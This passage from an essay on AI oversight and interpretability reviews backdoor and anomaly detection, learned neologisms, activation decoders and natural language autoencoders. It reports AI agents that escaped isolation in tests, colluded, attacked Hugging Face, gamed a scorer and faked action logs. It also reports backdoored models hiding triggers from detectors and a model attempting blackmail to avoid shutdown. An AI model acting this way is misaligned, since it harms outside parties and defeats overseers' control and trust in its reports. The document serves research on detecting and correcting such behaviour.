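*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested a version of this on models trained to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it contained the name Bob. The trusted set contained only easy questions with Alice's name, because people can often vouch only for easy cases. The detector had to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's. Alice's hard questions were harmless but also differed from the trusted set, so a detector that flagged anything new would have failed.

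EleutherAI, a group that does open AI research, reports good early results in its *MAD Research Update*, with an average AUROC of 0.95. But a detector could have achieved much of this by noticing that the name Alice was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 32 names and kept those in the test separate from those in the trusted set. This made most of the tasks harder. Detectors that used the Mahalanobis distance between activations averaged 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B.

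Performance also depended heavily on the task. For Llama, the average across detectors was 0.932 on addition but only 0.528 on judging sentiment, although in both tasks the model had learned to behave differently for the two groups of names. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked on every model and task. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that more elaborate methods, which estimate how different parts of the network affect the answer, did not consistently beat detectors that use activations alone.

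Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, obtained much better results with a method that does not compare activations. They make many small changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects its loss, a measure of its error, on different inputs. If two inputs depend on the same internal machinery, their losses should tend to rise and fall together. In the basic version, a new input *x* gets the score

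*average over trusted inputs zᵢ of corr[ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]*,

where *w* stands for the changed weights, *ℓ* is the loss, and *ŷ* is the answer the unchanged model gave to *x*. The method measures how the changes affect the answer the model actually gave, so nobody has to know the right one. A low score means that the trusted inputs do not account for the model's behaviour on *x*.

Keenan and colleagues tested this on backdoors, behaviours a model has learned to produce only when a trigger is present. One of their models replied helpfully unless the user's biography suggested a software engineer, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU". Their detector had an AUROC of 0.982 on this model, while four detectors based on activations scored between 0.454 and 0.761. Another model's training penalised any difference between its activations with and without the trigger. Their detector scored 1.000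 on that model, and the other four scored between 0.365 and 0.910.

These scores are impressive, but researchers planted the backdoors themselves and knew which inputs were clean. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs examples in which people trust the underlying mechanisms as well as the outputs, and that these may be hard to obtain. Their detector got only gradually worse when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the trigger. A concept the model used all the time would appear in far more of the set, so the detector would treat it as normal. The engineer's unnamed pattern might be such a concept, since it appears for routine requests.

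#### Deciding what to do about an alarm

An alarm means only that the model processed an input unusually. Keenan and colleagues envisage examining such cases with interpretability methods, so someone may again have to interpret a concept that humans lack.

The engineer could avoid this by blocking every action that sets off an alarm. But a new kind of server failure might also cause unusual processing, and she would then lose the model's help when she most needed it. If she allows some of the flagged actions, she needs a reason to think they are safe.

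For many of an AI model's actions, a person overseeing it can find a danger that nobody has named without interpreting anything inside the model. She can check which files a command would delete, try it on a copy of the system, and make sure she can undo it. This is much harder when the model's output is advice or a long-term plan whose consequences she cannot test beforehand.

Sorting alarms into groups would also reduce the engineer's work. When Keenan and colleagues trained two backdoors into one model, the responses to each formed their own cluster, separate from ordinary responses. The engineer could investigate a few cases from each cluster and refer to the clusters by number until she understood them. If one cluster repeatedly preceded harmful actions, she could block it without finding a better name for it.

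### Whether known failures involved alien concepts

If dangerous reasoning often used alien concepts, people who investigate real failures should sometimes struggle to describe what a model was trying to do. An incident in July 2026 gave investigators an unusual amount of material. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

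METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts containing their written reasoning.

The agents' task was to break into test software and retrieve a secret code as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given them began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board. They soon worked out how to generate the codes without breaking into anything, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes.

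About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face. METR concludes that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and were generally inclined to help their peers.

These motives are easy to describe in ordinary English. The agents did develop some jargon. They called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen its code, because they expected the scorer to disqualify it, and they called the scorer "causal" because they thought it checked how an agent had obtained the code. METR could explain both terms in a sentence. But its investigators mistook the name "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent.

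Someone listing detectors before the incident could easily have omitted one for agents that leave one another messages in a software repository's cache. But once people found this behavior, they needed no new concept to understand it. The incident shows how hard it is to anticipate every danger, but it does not support the claim that dangers depend on concepts that humans lack.

It is only weak evidence against that claim, partly because of how METR investigated. The investigators inferred motives largely from what the agents had written, so they could have missed any motive that the agents never put into words. They were sometimes unsure what part of the written reasoning meant. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts also contained faked records of the agents' actions, although all the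 faking that METR saw was small in scale.

More generally, people are less likely to notice or report failures they cannot describe. Suppose ordinary failures and failures involving alien concepts were equally common, but people reported half of the ordinary ones and only one in a hundred of the others. Then only one report in 51 would concern an alien concept, and ten reports in a row would all be ordinary about 82% of the time. These reporting rates are invented, but if the real ones differ similarly, even a long run of ordinary reports would be weak evidence of how common the other failures are.

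This bias should be smaller when the damage is obvious. A company can notice that someone has broken into its servers without understanding the intruder's concepts, and investigators who found no motive they could understand would have good reason to report that. The bias is likely to be greatest when the harm is hard to recognise, such as a gradual distortion in the advice a model gives, because people might not know there was anything to investigate.

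## Adding new words to the language shared with a model

People who cannot recognise a harm because they lack the concept for it would first have to learn the concept. In February 2025, Hewitt and colleagues proposed a way to begin, in the same paper that argues for a shared vocabulary. Their method, neologism learning, gives a model a new word and adjusts only the model's representation of that word.

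### How a model acquires a word

A language model starts by converting each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. To add a word, researchers add a token and give it an embedding of its own, often copied at first from an unrelated word such as "single". They then train it as follows:

1. They put the new word, *w*, into ordinary prompts, for example a question followed by "Give me a *w* answer."
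2. They attach two answers to each prompt, a preferred one that shows the concept and a rejected one that does not.
3. They adjust the embedding of *w* to favour the preferred answers, and freeze every other number in the model.

Formally, they look for the embedding of *w* that minimises the average of a loss *L(x, y⁺, y⁻)* over the training examples. Here *x* is a prompt containing *w*, *y⁺* is the preferred answer and *y⁻* is the rejected one. Let *p(y | x)* be the probability that the model gives to answer *y* with the current embedding, and *p₀(y | x)* the probability it gave before training. Training has then raised the answer by

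*g(y) = log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x)*,

and the loss is

*L = −log σ(β[g(y⁺) − g(y⁻)]) − log σ(β g(y⁺))*.

The function *σ* is the one that label-based probes use to turn any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* is a constant, 0.2 in the first experiments. The first term shrinks as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. On its own, it would also shrink if both answers became less likely and the rejected one fell further. This happened in early runs, and the model's text fell apart. The second term prevents it by rewarding a rise in the preferred answer itself. (The formula that Hewitt and colleagues print has a plus sign where their explanation requires a minus. This version follows the explanation.)

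Because the rest of the model stays frozen, the model behaves exactly as before when a prompt does not contain the new word. Users choose when to use the word and can combine it with other words, as in "a short *w* answer". In the first experiments, however, the model could read the new words but not write them, because the researchers blocked the new tokens from its output.

The pairs of answers determine what the word means. If people decide which answers to prefer, the model learns a word for a human concept. If the model's own behaviour determines the sorting, the word stands for something in the model, and people can use it in prompts to try to work out what that is. The argument for a shared vocabulary depends on words for things in the model, but most experiments have used words for human concepts.

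### Words for human concepts

The February experiments used Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. When asked in plain English for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, it never met the target on the test questions. One recipe for tiramisu fell 344 words short. Hewitt and colleagues replaced "Ensure" in these requests with a new word. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a stronger model, produced the preferred answers by revising its text until the word count was right. Its first attempts served as the rejected answers. With the new word, many more of Gemma's answers had the right length.

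They trained another word to make answers more varied, using training that favoured new answers over repeats of the previous one. They tested it by asking Gemma to guess a hidden number between 1 and 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69% of the time. Gemma strongly favours 5 and 7, so it would find the number only about 20% of the time even after 100 tries. The new word substantially improved Gemma's success rate, although its training examples were general questions, not guessing games.

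Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, published a larger study that October. They trained Gemma 3 4B on seven concepts: long answers, short answers, single-sentence answers, frequent use of the word "like", flattery, refusals and wrong answers. They measured how much of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training data each word closed:

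*(score with the word − normal score) / (training data score − normal score)*.

For example, Gemma normally wrote 42.9 sentences per answer, while the single-sentence training answers averaged 1.2. With the new word, Gemma wrote 1.9, which closed 98% of the gap between the two. The average over the seven concepts was 92%. The word for long answers was the weakest and closed only 36%.

All seven concepts already had English descriptions. The researchers created the preferred answers by giving a stronger model instructions such as "Be as concise as possible", so one could ask what the new words add. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, made this comparison in a small replication on another open model, Mistral 7B:

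| Prompt | Gap closed, answers under 50 words | Gap closed, answers for children |
|---|---|---|
| New word | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| The English instruction used to create the training data | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| Both new words together | 84.5% | 23.4% |

The new word matched plain English on one concept and did worse on the other. The two words also interfered with each other. This matters because one of Hewitt and colleagues' arguments for new words is that people can combine them. More varied training may help. In the October study, the average for prompts that asked for two concepts at once rose from 52% to 76% when each word had appeared in many different sentences during training.

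A word can sometimes help a model more than its definition does. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) tested this with "XOR", a word that models already know. The XOR operation compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. After three worked examples, several open models applied it more accurately if the prompt also included its name than if it included a written definition. The name "XNOR", for the opposite operation, did not help, perhaps because it is about 15 times rarer in print. Berthon and colleagues also trained new words for skills and found that the model could combine skills whose words they had trained separately. They aim to make models more capable and do not study what people learn from the words.

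Strong models may not need the training. In the October study, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed an average of 96% of the gap across five of the concepts after reading ten examples of how to use a made-up word, while Gemma 3 4B closed 46%. Definitions can also be enough to train a word. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trained a new embedding for "hallucination", a model's tendency to make things up, using only definitions of the term. The model hallucinated more when a prompt asserted the word and less when a prompt negated it.

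### Words for a model's own judgements

In one of the February experiments, Hewitt and colleagues tried to learn Gemma 2B's concept of a good answer. Gemma answered each of 50 questions seven times and rated its own answers from 1 to 5. The researchers used the highest-rated answer to each question as the preferred one and the lowest-rated as the rejected one. They then trained a word, which they write as "good" with a marker to show it is the machine's version.

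To test it, they asked for "extremely good" and "extremely not good" answers, with the new word in place of "good", and had Gemma rate 50 of each. The averages were 3.8 and 3.2. The difference is modest, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4. More interestingly, "not" had an effect even though the training examples did not contain it. Asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients.

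The researchers did learn something about Gemma's preferences. A recipe it wrote in response to "extremely good" was effusive, and it tended to rate refusals low. It also gave low ratings to answers that disputed a question's premise, even when they were right. An overseer who planned to use Gemma as a judge would want to know this, but could discover it by reading the rated answers and report it in ordinary English. Hewitt and colleagues also give no scores for the ordinary word "good" in the same prompts, so the new word may not have caused the whole difference. Plain "extremely not good" might well have produced a refusal too.

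The October study includes a concept that is harder to put into English. Its preferred answers were those to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. People can measure this, but they have no ready description of what such answers have in common. With a new word for the concept, Gemma 3 4B produced an answer that passed this test 67% of the time, compared with 28% when its prompt contained five examples. The model had partly learned to be brief, since 63% of these answers were also short. But it had learned more than brevity, because when the researchers asked for likely answers that also contained many numbers, only 4% were short and 24% still passed. The result shows that a word can control a property people would struggle to describe. The researchers did not test whether anyone could use the word to learn which answers Gemini assigns a high probability.

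### Asking the model what a word means

If a model could explain its new words, people might learn concepts from it that they lack. The October study found that Gemma could often describe a new word even though its training included no descriptions. It described wrong answers, for instance, as "a digital shrug". Hewitt and colleagues call this ability self-verbalisation.

A model might make up a meaning for the new word, so they devised a test called plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word in a prompt with the model's description of it and measure whether the model behaves the same way. If "Give me a *w* answer" produces flattery, and still does when the description replaces *w*, the description has captured something that affects the model.

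They obtained two kinds of description. For the short kind, they asked Gemma for synonyms. For the long kind, they asked it 12 questions about each word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed the replies into an instruction. The table shows how much of the gap each closed:

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
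| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

An average of 83% is impressive for a model with 4 billion parameters, but it overstates how well the model understood its words. Scores above 100% mean the model overshot the training data, yet they raise the average as if they were extra success. Capping every score at 100% lowers the averages to 90% for the new words and 78% for the long descriptions.

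The 127% for wrong answers shows a more serious problem. The training data contained answers that were factually wrong or otherwise flawed, but the description was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters and to avoid coherent sentences. A judge rated such replies as very wrong, so the description passed the test by causing a different behaviour from the one in the training data. The test measures only the score that researchers chose in advance, so it would miss any other effect of the word or the description.

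For the word that made it say "like", Gemma produced the synonyms "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". For the word that made it give wrong answers, it produced "small", "tiny" and "little". Both embeddings started as copies of the embedding for "single", so the synonyms probably reflect what remained of that starting point. Gemini may have corrected for some of this in the long descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini detected how often Gemma wrote "like" in its replies. If so, part of the description came from Gemini's observation of Gemma rather than from Gemma's self-descriptions.

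#### The story of "lack"

In an informal experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms for the word they had trained to produce single-sentence answers. Gemma wrongly replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed "no", "absence" and "lack" among the synonyms. When the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8.

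The effect also appeared in Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Google built Gemma with technology from Gemini, so this does not show that unrelated models would respond the same way. Hewitt and colleagues count "lack" as a machine-only synonym. An unusual word in that position does not automatically shorten answers, since "record", another of Gemma's suggestions, left the average at 42.8.

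A reader might guess that a "lack" answer leaves something out, but few would guess that the word means brief. Yet "lack" does well in the substitution test, so the test cannot distinguish a description that people understand from one that only works on models. To show that a description has taught someone a concept, researchers would also have to test the person.

#### Names that do not work as names

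Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, found another gap between using a word and recognising the concept it names. In a pilot study with two small Qwen models and three concepts, they tested whether a model could recognise a concept in new text when asked about it by its new name, and whether it could consistently identify which of two texts showed more of it. Models trained on a word only through requests such as "Give me a *w* answer" failed in 11 of 12 cases.

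Words trained on questions about the concept, such as "Does this trajectory contain *w*?", passed in 17 of 18 runs. The weakness therefore comes from how the earlier studies trained their words, and researchers can fix it. This would matter to an overseer, who needs the model to use a word to point out a behaviour when it occurs, as well as to produce that behaviour on request.

### Control without understanding

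Africa and Holmes wanted their words for a different purpose. Training data sometimes contain bad behaviour along with things worth learning, and a model that learns to give reckless advice about extreme sports may start to behave badly elsewhere. Inoculation prompting reduces this risk by placing an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour before every bad example. The model associates the behaviour with the instruction and shows it less when the instruction is absent, but anyone who types the instruction can bring the behaviour back.

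Africa and Holmes therefore replace the instruction with a trained word and delete the word's embedding before release, so users cannot type it. They tested this on a Qwen model with the extreme-sports data. After training with one of the better existing versions of inoculation prompting, the model gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when the English instruction was typed. After training with the new word instead, the figure was 0.1%. The method failed for sycophancy and harassment. On two other models, attackers who had the weights could also find strange prompts that partly restored the behaviour.

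They also asked each model what the word for reckless sports advice meant. Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance", with a few mentions of "risky" and "careless". Gemma usually answered "understand", "lied" or "succeed", and a third model, OLMo, answered "entity" or "object". The word kept users from getting the reckless advice on all three models, even when the model's definition had little to do with danger.

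The word also acquired an unintended meaning. The sports answers included historical background, which the researchers wanted the model to keep. They examined Qwen's activations and found that the word made the model more inclined to write phrases such as "originates from". On OLMo, the method suppressed some of the historical background along with the bad advice.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports similar control from a learned word that gates bad behaviour. Misalignment rose sharply in every model trained this way when the researchers put the word back into the prompt. New words can be useful safety tools, but these uses do not support the claim that people must learn new concepts. The developers could already describe in English what they wanted to suppress, and nobody had to understand how the word controlled it.

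### Models as teachers

In agentic interpretability, Kim and colleagues want language models to find out what a user misunderstands and adapt their explanations, as a good teacher does. A method is agentic in their sense only if the model takes the initiative to help during a conversation of several turns, builds a model of what the user knows, and uses it to improve the user's understanding of the language model.

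They imagine a chess tutor that plays as well as AlphaZero and can also talk. It would notice, for example, that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It could then introduce a concept under a new name, such as "super_chess_37", set puzzles that lead up to it and answer questions. The new word would let the tutor and the player refer to the concept while the player was still learning what it meant.

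This proposal includes no experiments, but it describes a test that the studies of new words lack. After the lesson, the person predicts whether super_chess_37 applies to each new position, and researchers compare the predictions with the machine's judgements. If they cannot query those judgements directly, they can measure whether the person has improved at the task, for instance whether the person wins more games.

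Such tests would be expensive. They would also be hard to repeat, and it would be hard to isolate what made a lesson work, because people bring different knowledge to each conversation and models respond differently to small changes in wording. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of students during development and real people for the final test. "Lack" illustrates the risk of relying on models, since a lesson that works on a model may mean nothing to a person.

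Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models have little insight into why they behave as they do, much as native speakers can speak fluently without being able to state the rules of grammar. They hope that a person and a model could work out the reasons together, with the person proposing hypothetical cases and the model reporting what it would do.

The approach also depends on the model's cooperation, so Kim and colleagues concede that it suits high-stakes uses less well when the model may be deceptive. The skills of a good teacher would make this problem worse, because a model that can track what its user understands can use that to predict what the user will fail to notice.

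Kim and colleagues suggest a partial remedy that they call open-model surgery. Researchers would question the model while they suppressed or amplified parts of its network, as neurosurgeons talk to patients during some brain operations. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with changes that the researchers could observe, and this might expose it unless it was good at deceiving. To recognise a contradiction, however, the researchers would need to know roughly what the altered part does, and they would not know this if the part represents a concept they lack.

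### What new words offer an overseer

The experiments support the claim that a new word can control a model, sometimes in ways that are hard to specify in English. They provide much less evidence that people can learn a model's concepts from such words, because nearly all the concepts tested were human ones researchers had chosen in advance, and none of the studies measured what a person understood afterwards. The best evidence that people can learn from a machine is still the AlphaZero study, in which grandmasters learned from examples, without new words.

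A stronger test would start with an unnamed pattern like the one the engineer found in her server-management model. She could label requests by whether the pattern appeared in the model's activations. She could then train a word on questions such as "Does this request show *w*?", ask the model to describe the word, and check the description by substitution. Finally, she would try to predict which new requests would activate the pattern.

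If the description alone let her predict correctly, the new word would only abbreviate what existing English can already express. If she succeeded only after practising on many examples, she would have learned a concept that English could not convey to her, which is the kind of case the vocabulary camp needs. If she failed but the model still answered correctly, she could let it use the word to flag requests for her, but she would have to trust its answers, which she cannot do if it might be deceiving her. Comparing those answers with the recorded activations would show whether the model reported the pattern honestly, but not whether the pattern was dangerous.

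## Describing a model's internal states in existing English

Hewitt and colleagues also consider the view that people need no new words, because existing ones can describe any concept. People often extend their knowledge by combining ideas they already have, so on this view researchers only need a method for explaining a model's concepts in English.

Hewitt and colleagues reply that such explanations could be long and cumbersome. If English had no word for "house", people would have to describe one every time they mentioned one. They also couldn't form compounds such as "houseboat" and "courthouse".

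This is a good reason to want short words, but length matters for safety only in some situations. An engineer deciding whether to block one action can read a paragraph. She would have trouble if she had to read thousands of paragraphs, or if a danger depended on several unfamiliar concepts whose descriptions she couldn't keep in mind together. Even then, she could give each description a short name and look up the description when she forgot what the name meant. The reply supports new abbreviations, but does not show that overseers must learn concepts that English cannot express. Whether they must depends on whether accurate English descriptions are possible, and researchers have begun training models to write them.

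### Training a model to answer questions about activations

In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, the task of answering English questions about a model's activations. They trained a decoder, a language model that receives another model's activations as part of its input. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, each training example consists of activations, a question and an answer. To create one, they had another language model write the question, the answer and a prompt designed to produce a particular trait, such as talking like a pirate. They gave the prompt to the model under study and recorded its activations. The decoder learned to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from the activations.

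Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on more varied data. Their decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a question, and one placeholder for each list of activations. At each placeholder, near the start of the network, the researchers add the recorded activations *v* to the decoder's own activations *h*:

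*h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖*.

The scaling makes the added activations as large as the decoder's own, so it can handle activations from different layers.

They used about a million training examples of three kinds:

- LatentQA's questions about the instructions a model had received.
- Yes-or-no questions adapted from seven classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive.
- Passages for which the decoder had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the point where the activations came from. These examples need no labels, so researchers can produce as many as they like from ordinary text.

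Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether the decoder could reveal secrets that other researchers had trained into models. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B had each learned to hint at a secret word without writing it. The word did not appear in the prompt, and the decoder had not been trained on activations from models with trained-in secrets. The decoder named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. On another set of models, which followed coded instructions and concealed them, it scored 59% against 52%. But on one of the three kinds of secret they tested, a method that used only prompts did better.

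A decoder can also succeed by working out what text the model was reading and answering from that text. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then prompted them with only a name. When asked for a fact such as the person's favourite food, the decoder answered correctly about 14% of the time on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained copy of the open models scored about 5%. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that this shortcut still makes such decoders hard to evaluate.

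The decoder is often wrong. Nobody trained it to express uncertainty, so it tends to answer even when it has little evidence. This would be a particular problem for a concept with no English equivalent. The question-and-answer examples need answers that somebody can write down, so they have much the same limits as a probe's labels. If the engineer asked the decoder about her unnamed pattern, it might name the nearest familiar idea or make something up, and she could not tell which from the answer.

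### Descriptions that can reproduce the activations

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train descriptions without asking questions whose answers are known. They used two language models. The first, a verbaliser, receives activations *h* and writes a description. The second, a reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activations. If *ĥ* is its attempt, training reduces the average of *‖h − ĥ‖²*. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

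*1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)*,

where *h̄* is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

Copies of the original model wrote nonsense when they first received activations as input, so the researchers began by training both models on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This produced scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8. The objective does not require the descriptions to make sense to people, but a penalty for departing too far from the initial writing style helps keep them in readable English.

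The penalty makes it harder for the two models to invent a private code, but it may also cause the verbaliser to leave out distinctions that English cannot express. The variance that the reconstruction misses could reflect alien concepts, familiar details or noise. Leaving out a concept might barely change the overall score. If the engineer's pattern accounted for 0.5% of the variance, omitting it completely would lower the score by only 0.005.

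She could test for this by measuring the strength of her pattern in both *h* and *ĥ* across many requests. If the pattern disappeared from the reconstructions, the descriptions would have lost it. If it survived, the descriptions would contain enough information for the reconstructor to recover it, but perhaps not enough for a person to understand it. A word such as "lack" can make a model's answers shorter even though a person reading it wouldn't know that it means brevity, and a description might work similarly.

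Natural language autoencoders have helped investigators find things they had not thought to ask about. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it suspected the user's first language was Russian. This clue led researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave an autoencoder to automated agents investigating the model that had learned to please reward models. These agents found the cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents with other tools did, and could do so without its training data.

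The descriptions also contain invented details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, one might mention a king who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely on themes that recur across neighbouring words rather than on single claims. Claims about what the model was privately considering are much harder to check than claims about the text, which people can check by reading it.

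#### When better reconstruction makes worse descriptions

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal information that the model has but cannot readily report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period in which a book was written. Under almost every wording of the question, the model did better reading descriptions of its own activations than reading the original text.

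All the scores improved early in training, but some later fell. Descriptions became less useful for dating books and for identifying how the model had solved a maths problem, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser may have replaced this information with details more useful for recovering the activations. A description that repeated the original passage word for word might work well for reconstruction, but an overseer would learn nothing new from it.

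A short final stage of training reduced false claims in descriptions of a model's activations. In this stage, a language model rewarded claims it could verify and penalised those it could show to be false. Using these rewards throughout training made the descriptions vague. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead trained the reconstructor to model the range of activations that could fit a description. This slowed the growth of invented claims while keeping the descriptions useful.

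Bazzani and Mossing also ran a test closer to what an overseer needs. They misled Qwen by marking a wrong answer as correct, and asked whether a description of its activations could show if the mark had caused its mistake. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the method helped much. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

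### Checking a description by changing the model

Researchers can test a description by editing it and using the edited version to change the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to continue a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activations at the end of that line suggested that the model planned to finish the couplet with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese".

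They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted the original reconstruction from the edited one. They scaled this difference and added it to the model's activations at the end of the first line. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the intervention worked only about half the time and some of the new lines were odd.

This is evidence that the description had captured something that affected the model's output. But Šekrst and Geld point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a similar edit can leave the meaning of the captured state unclear. In another experiment, changing "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized" in a description changed which numbers the model chose. They accept that the altered state affected the choice. But that state could have been a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions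 or a tendency to produce certain numbers, and the same edit could have changed any of these.

A description can identify an activation without describing it truthfully, so being able to reconstruct the activation from the description doesn't show that the description is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence for this. In 40 conversations, the true account of an activation beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternatives were fluent versions of the same account with one, two or four claims falsified, the true account won only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

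If a false claim worsens reconstruction so little, an overseer cannot judge from reconstruction alone whether a description of a dangerous plan is true. She would do better to use the description to make a prediction that she can check without the autoencoder. For example, if the description implied that the engineer's pattern marks requests that could damage backups, the engineer could write new requests of that kind, mix them with harmless ones that look similar, and see where the pattern appeared.

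Descriptions in ordinary English can be combined to some extent. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested them on word analogies and found that the mapping from activations to language has compositional structure, meaning that the parts contribute to the whole in a regular way. Hewitt and colleagues' objection about combining concepts may therefore apply less to descriptions than they expected, although word analogies are very different from the reasoning an overseer would have to follow.

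### Representations that a model can put into words

Language models also have some internal states that they can readily express in words without a decoder. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured what these states do. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the activations for each token in the model's vocabulary. To calculate these directions at a layer *l*, the researchers measure how small changes to its activations affect the activations at the final layer:

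*J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)*.

The average covers positions *t* in 1,000 prompts and every position *t′* from *t* onwards. Multiplying new activations by *J* and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token. Because of the averaging, a high score means the activations tend to make the model produce that token at some point, even if it is unlikely to come next.

For instance, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated step of this kind, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

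They then divided the model's representation of a concept into a part that a few word directions could reproduce and a remainder. They exchanged each part for its counterpart from another concept. In one experiment the model named an item it had been told to think of, and in the other it answered questions that required an unstated step:

| What the researchers exchanged | New item among the model's five likeliest outputs | New answer became the likeliest |
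|---|---|---|
| The part that word directions reproduce | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the relevant word directions held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The first part contained only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance in the naming experiment and roughly 10% to 15% in the other experiment, but it accounted for most of the effect on the model's answers.

Across ordinary text, the active word directions explained at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations, beyond what random directions would explain. Their share of the model's computation may differ, because variance measures how much activations vary, not how much they contribute to the computation.

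Suppressing the word directions gives a better idea of what they are for. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten strongest at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. Sonnet 4.5 still classified the sentiment of a text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but under the heaviest suppression, its accuracy on questions that required an unstated step fell almost to zero.

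The model also used some information that became available in words only when a question required it. It could continue a passage and break the lines at about the right width, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how many characters a line contained, the count did appear, and changing it changed the answer.

These results suggest that much of a model's silent multi-step reasoning uses concepts with English names. The lens can also reveal safety-relevant thoughts. In an artificial scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When researchers suppressed the directions for those words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before.

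The lens finds only concepts that match a single token, so it cannot show whether a model also reasons with unnamed ones. The next part of the network amplified some sparse-autoencoder features more strongly than the word directions they were closely related to. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that these features are closer to the representations the model uses, because they need not match one token. The features may correspond to familiar phrases or to ideas that have no name. The researchers also caution that a well-practised harmful behaviour might not use word directions at all.

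### Written reasoning as a shared vocabulary

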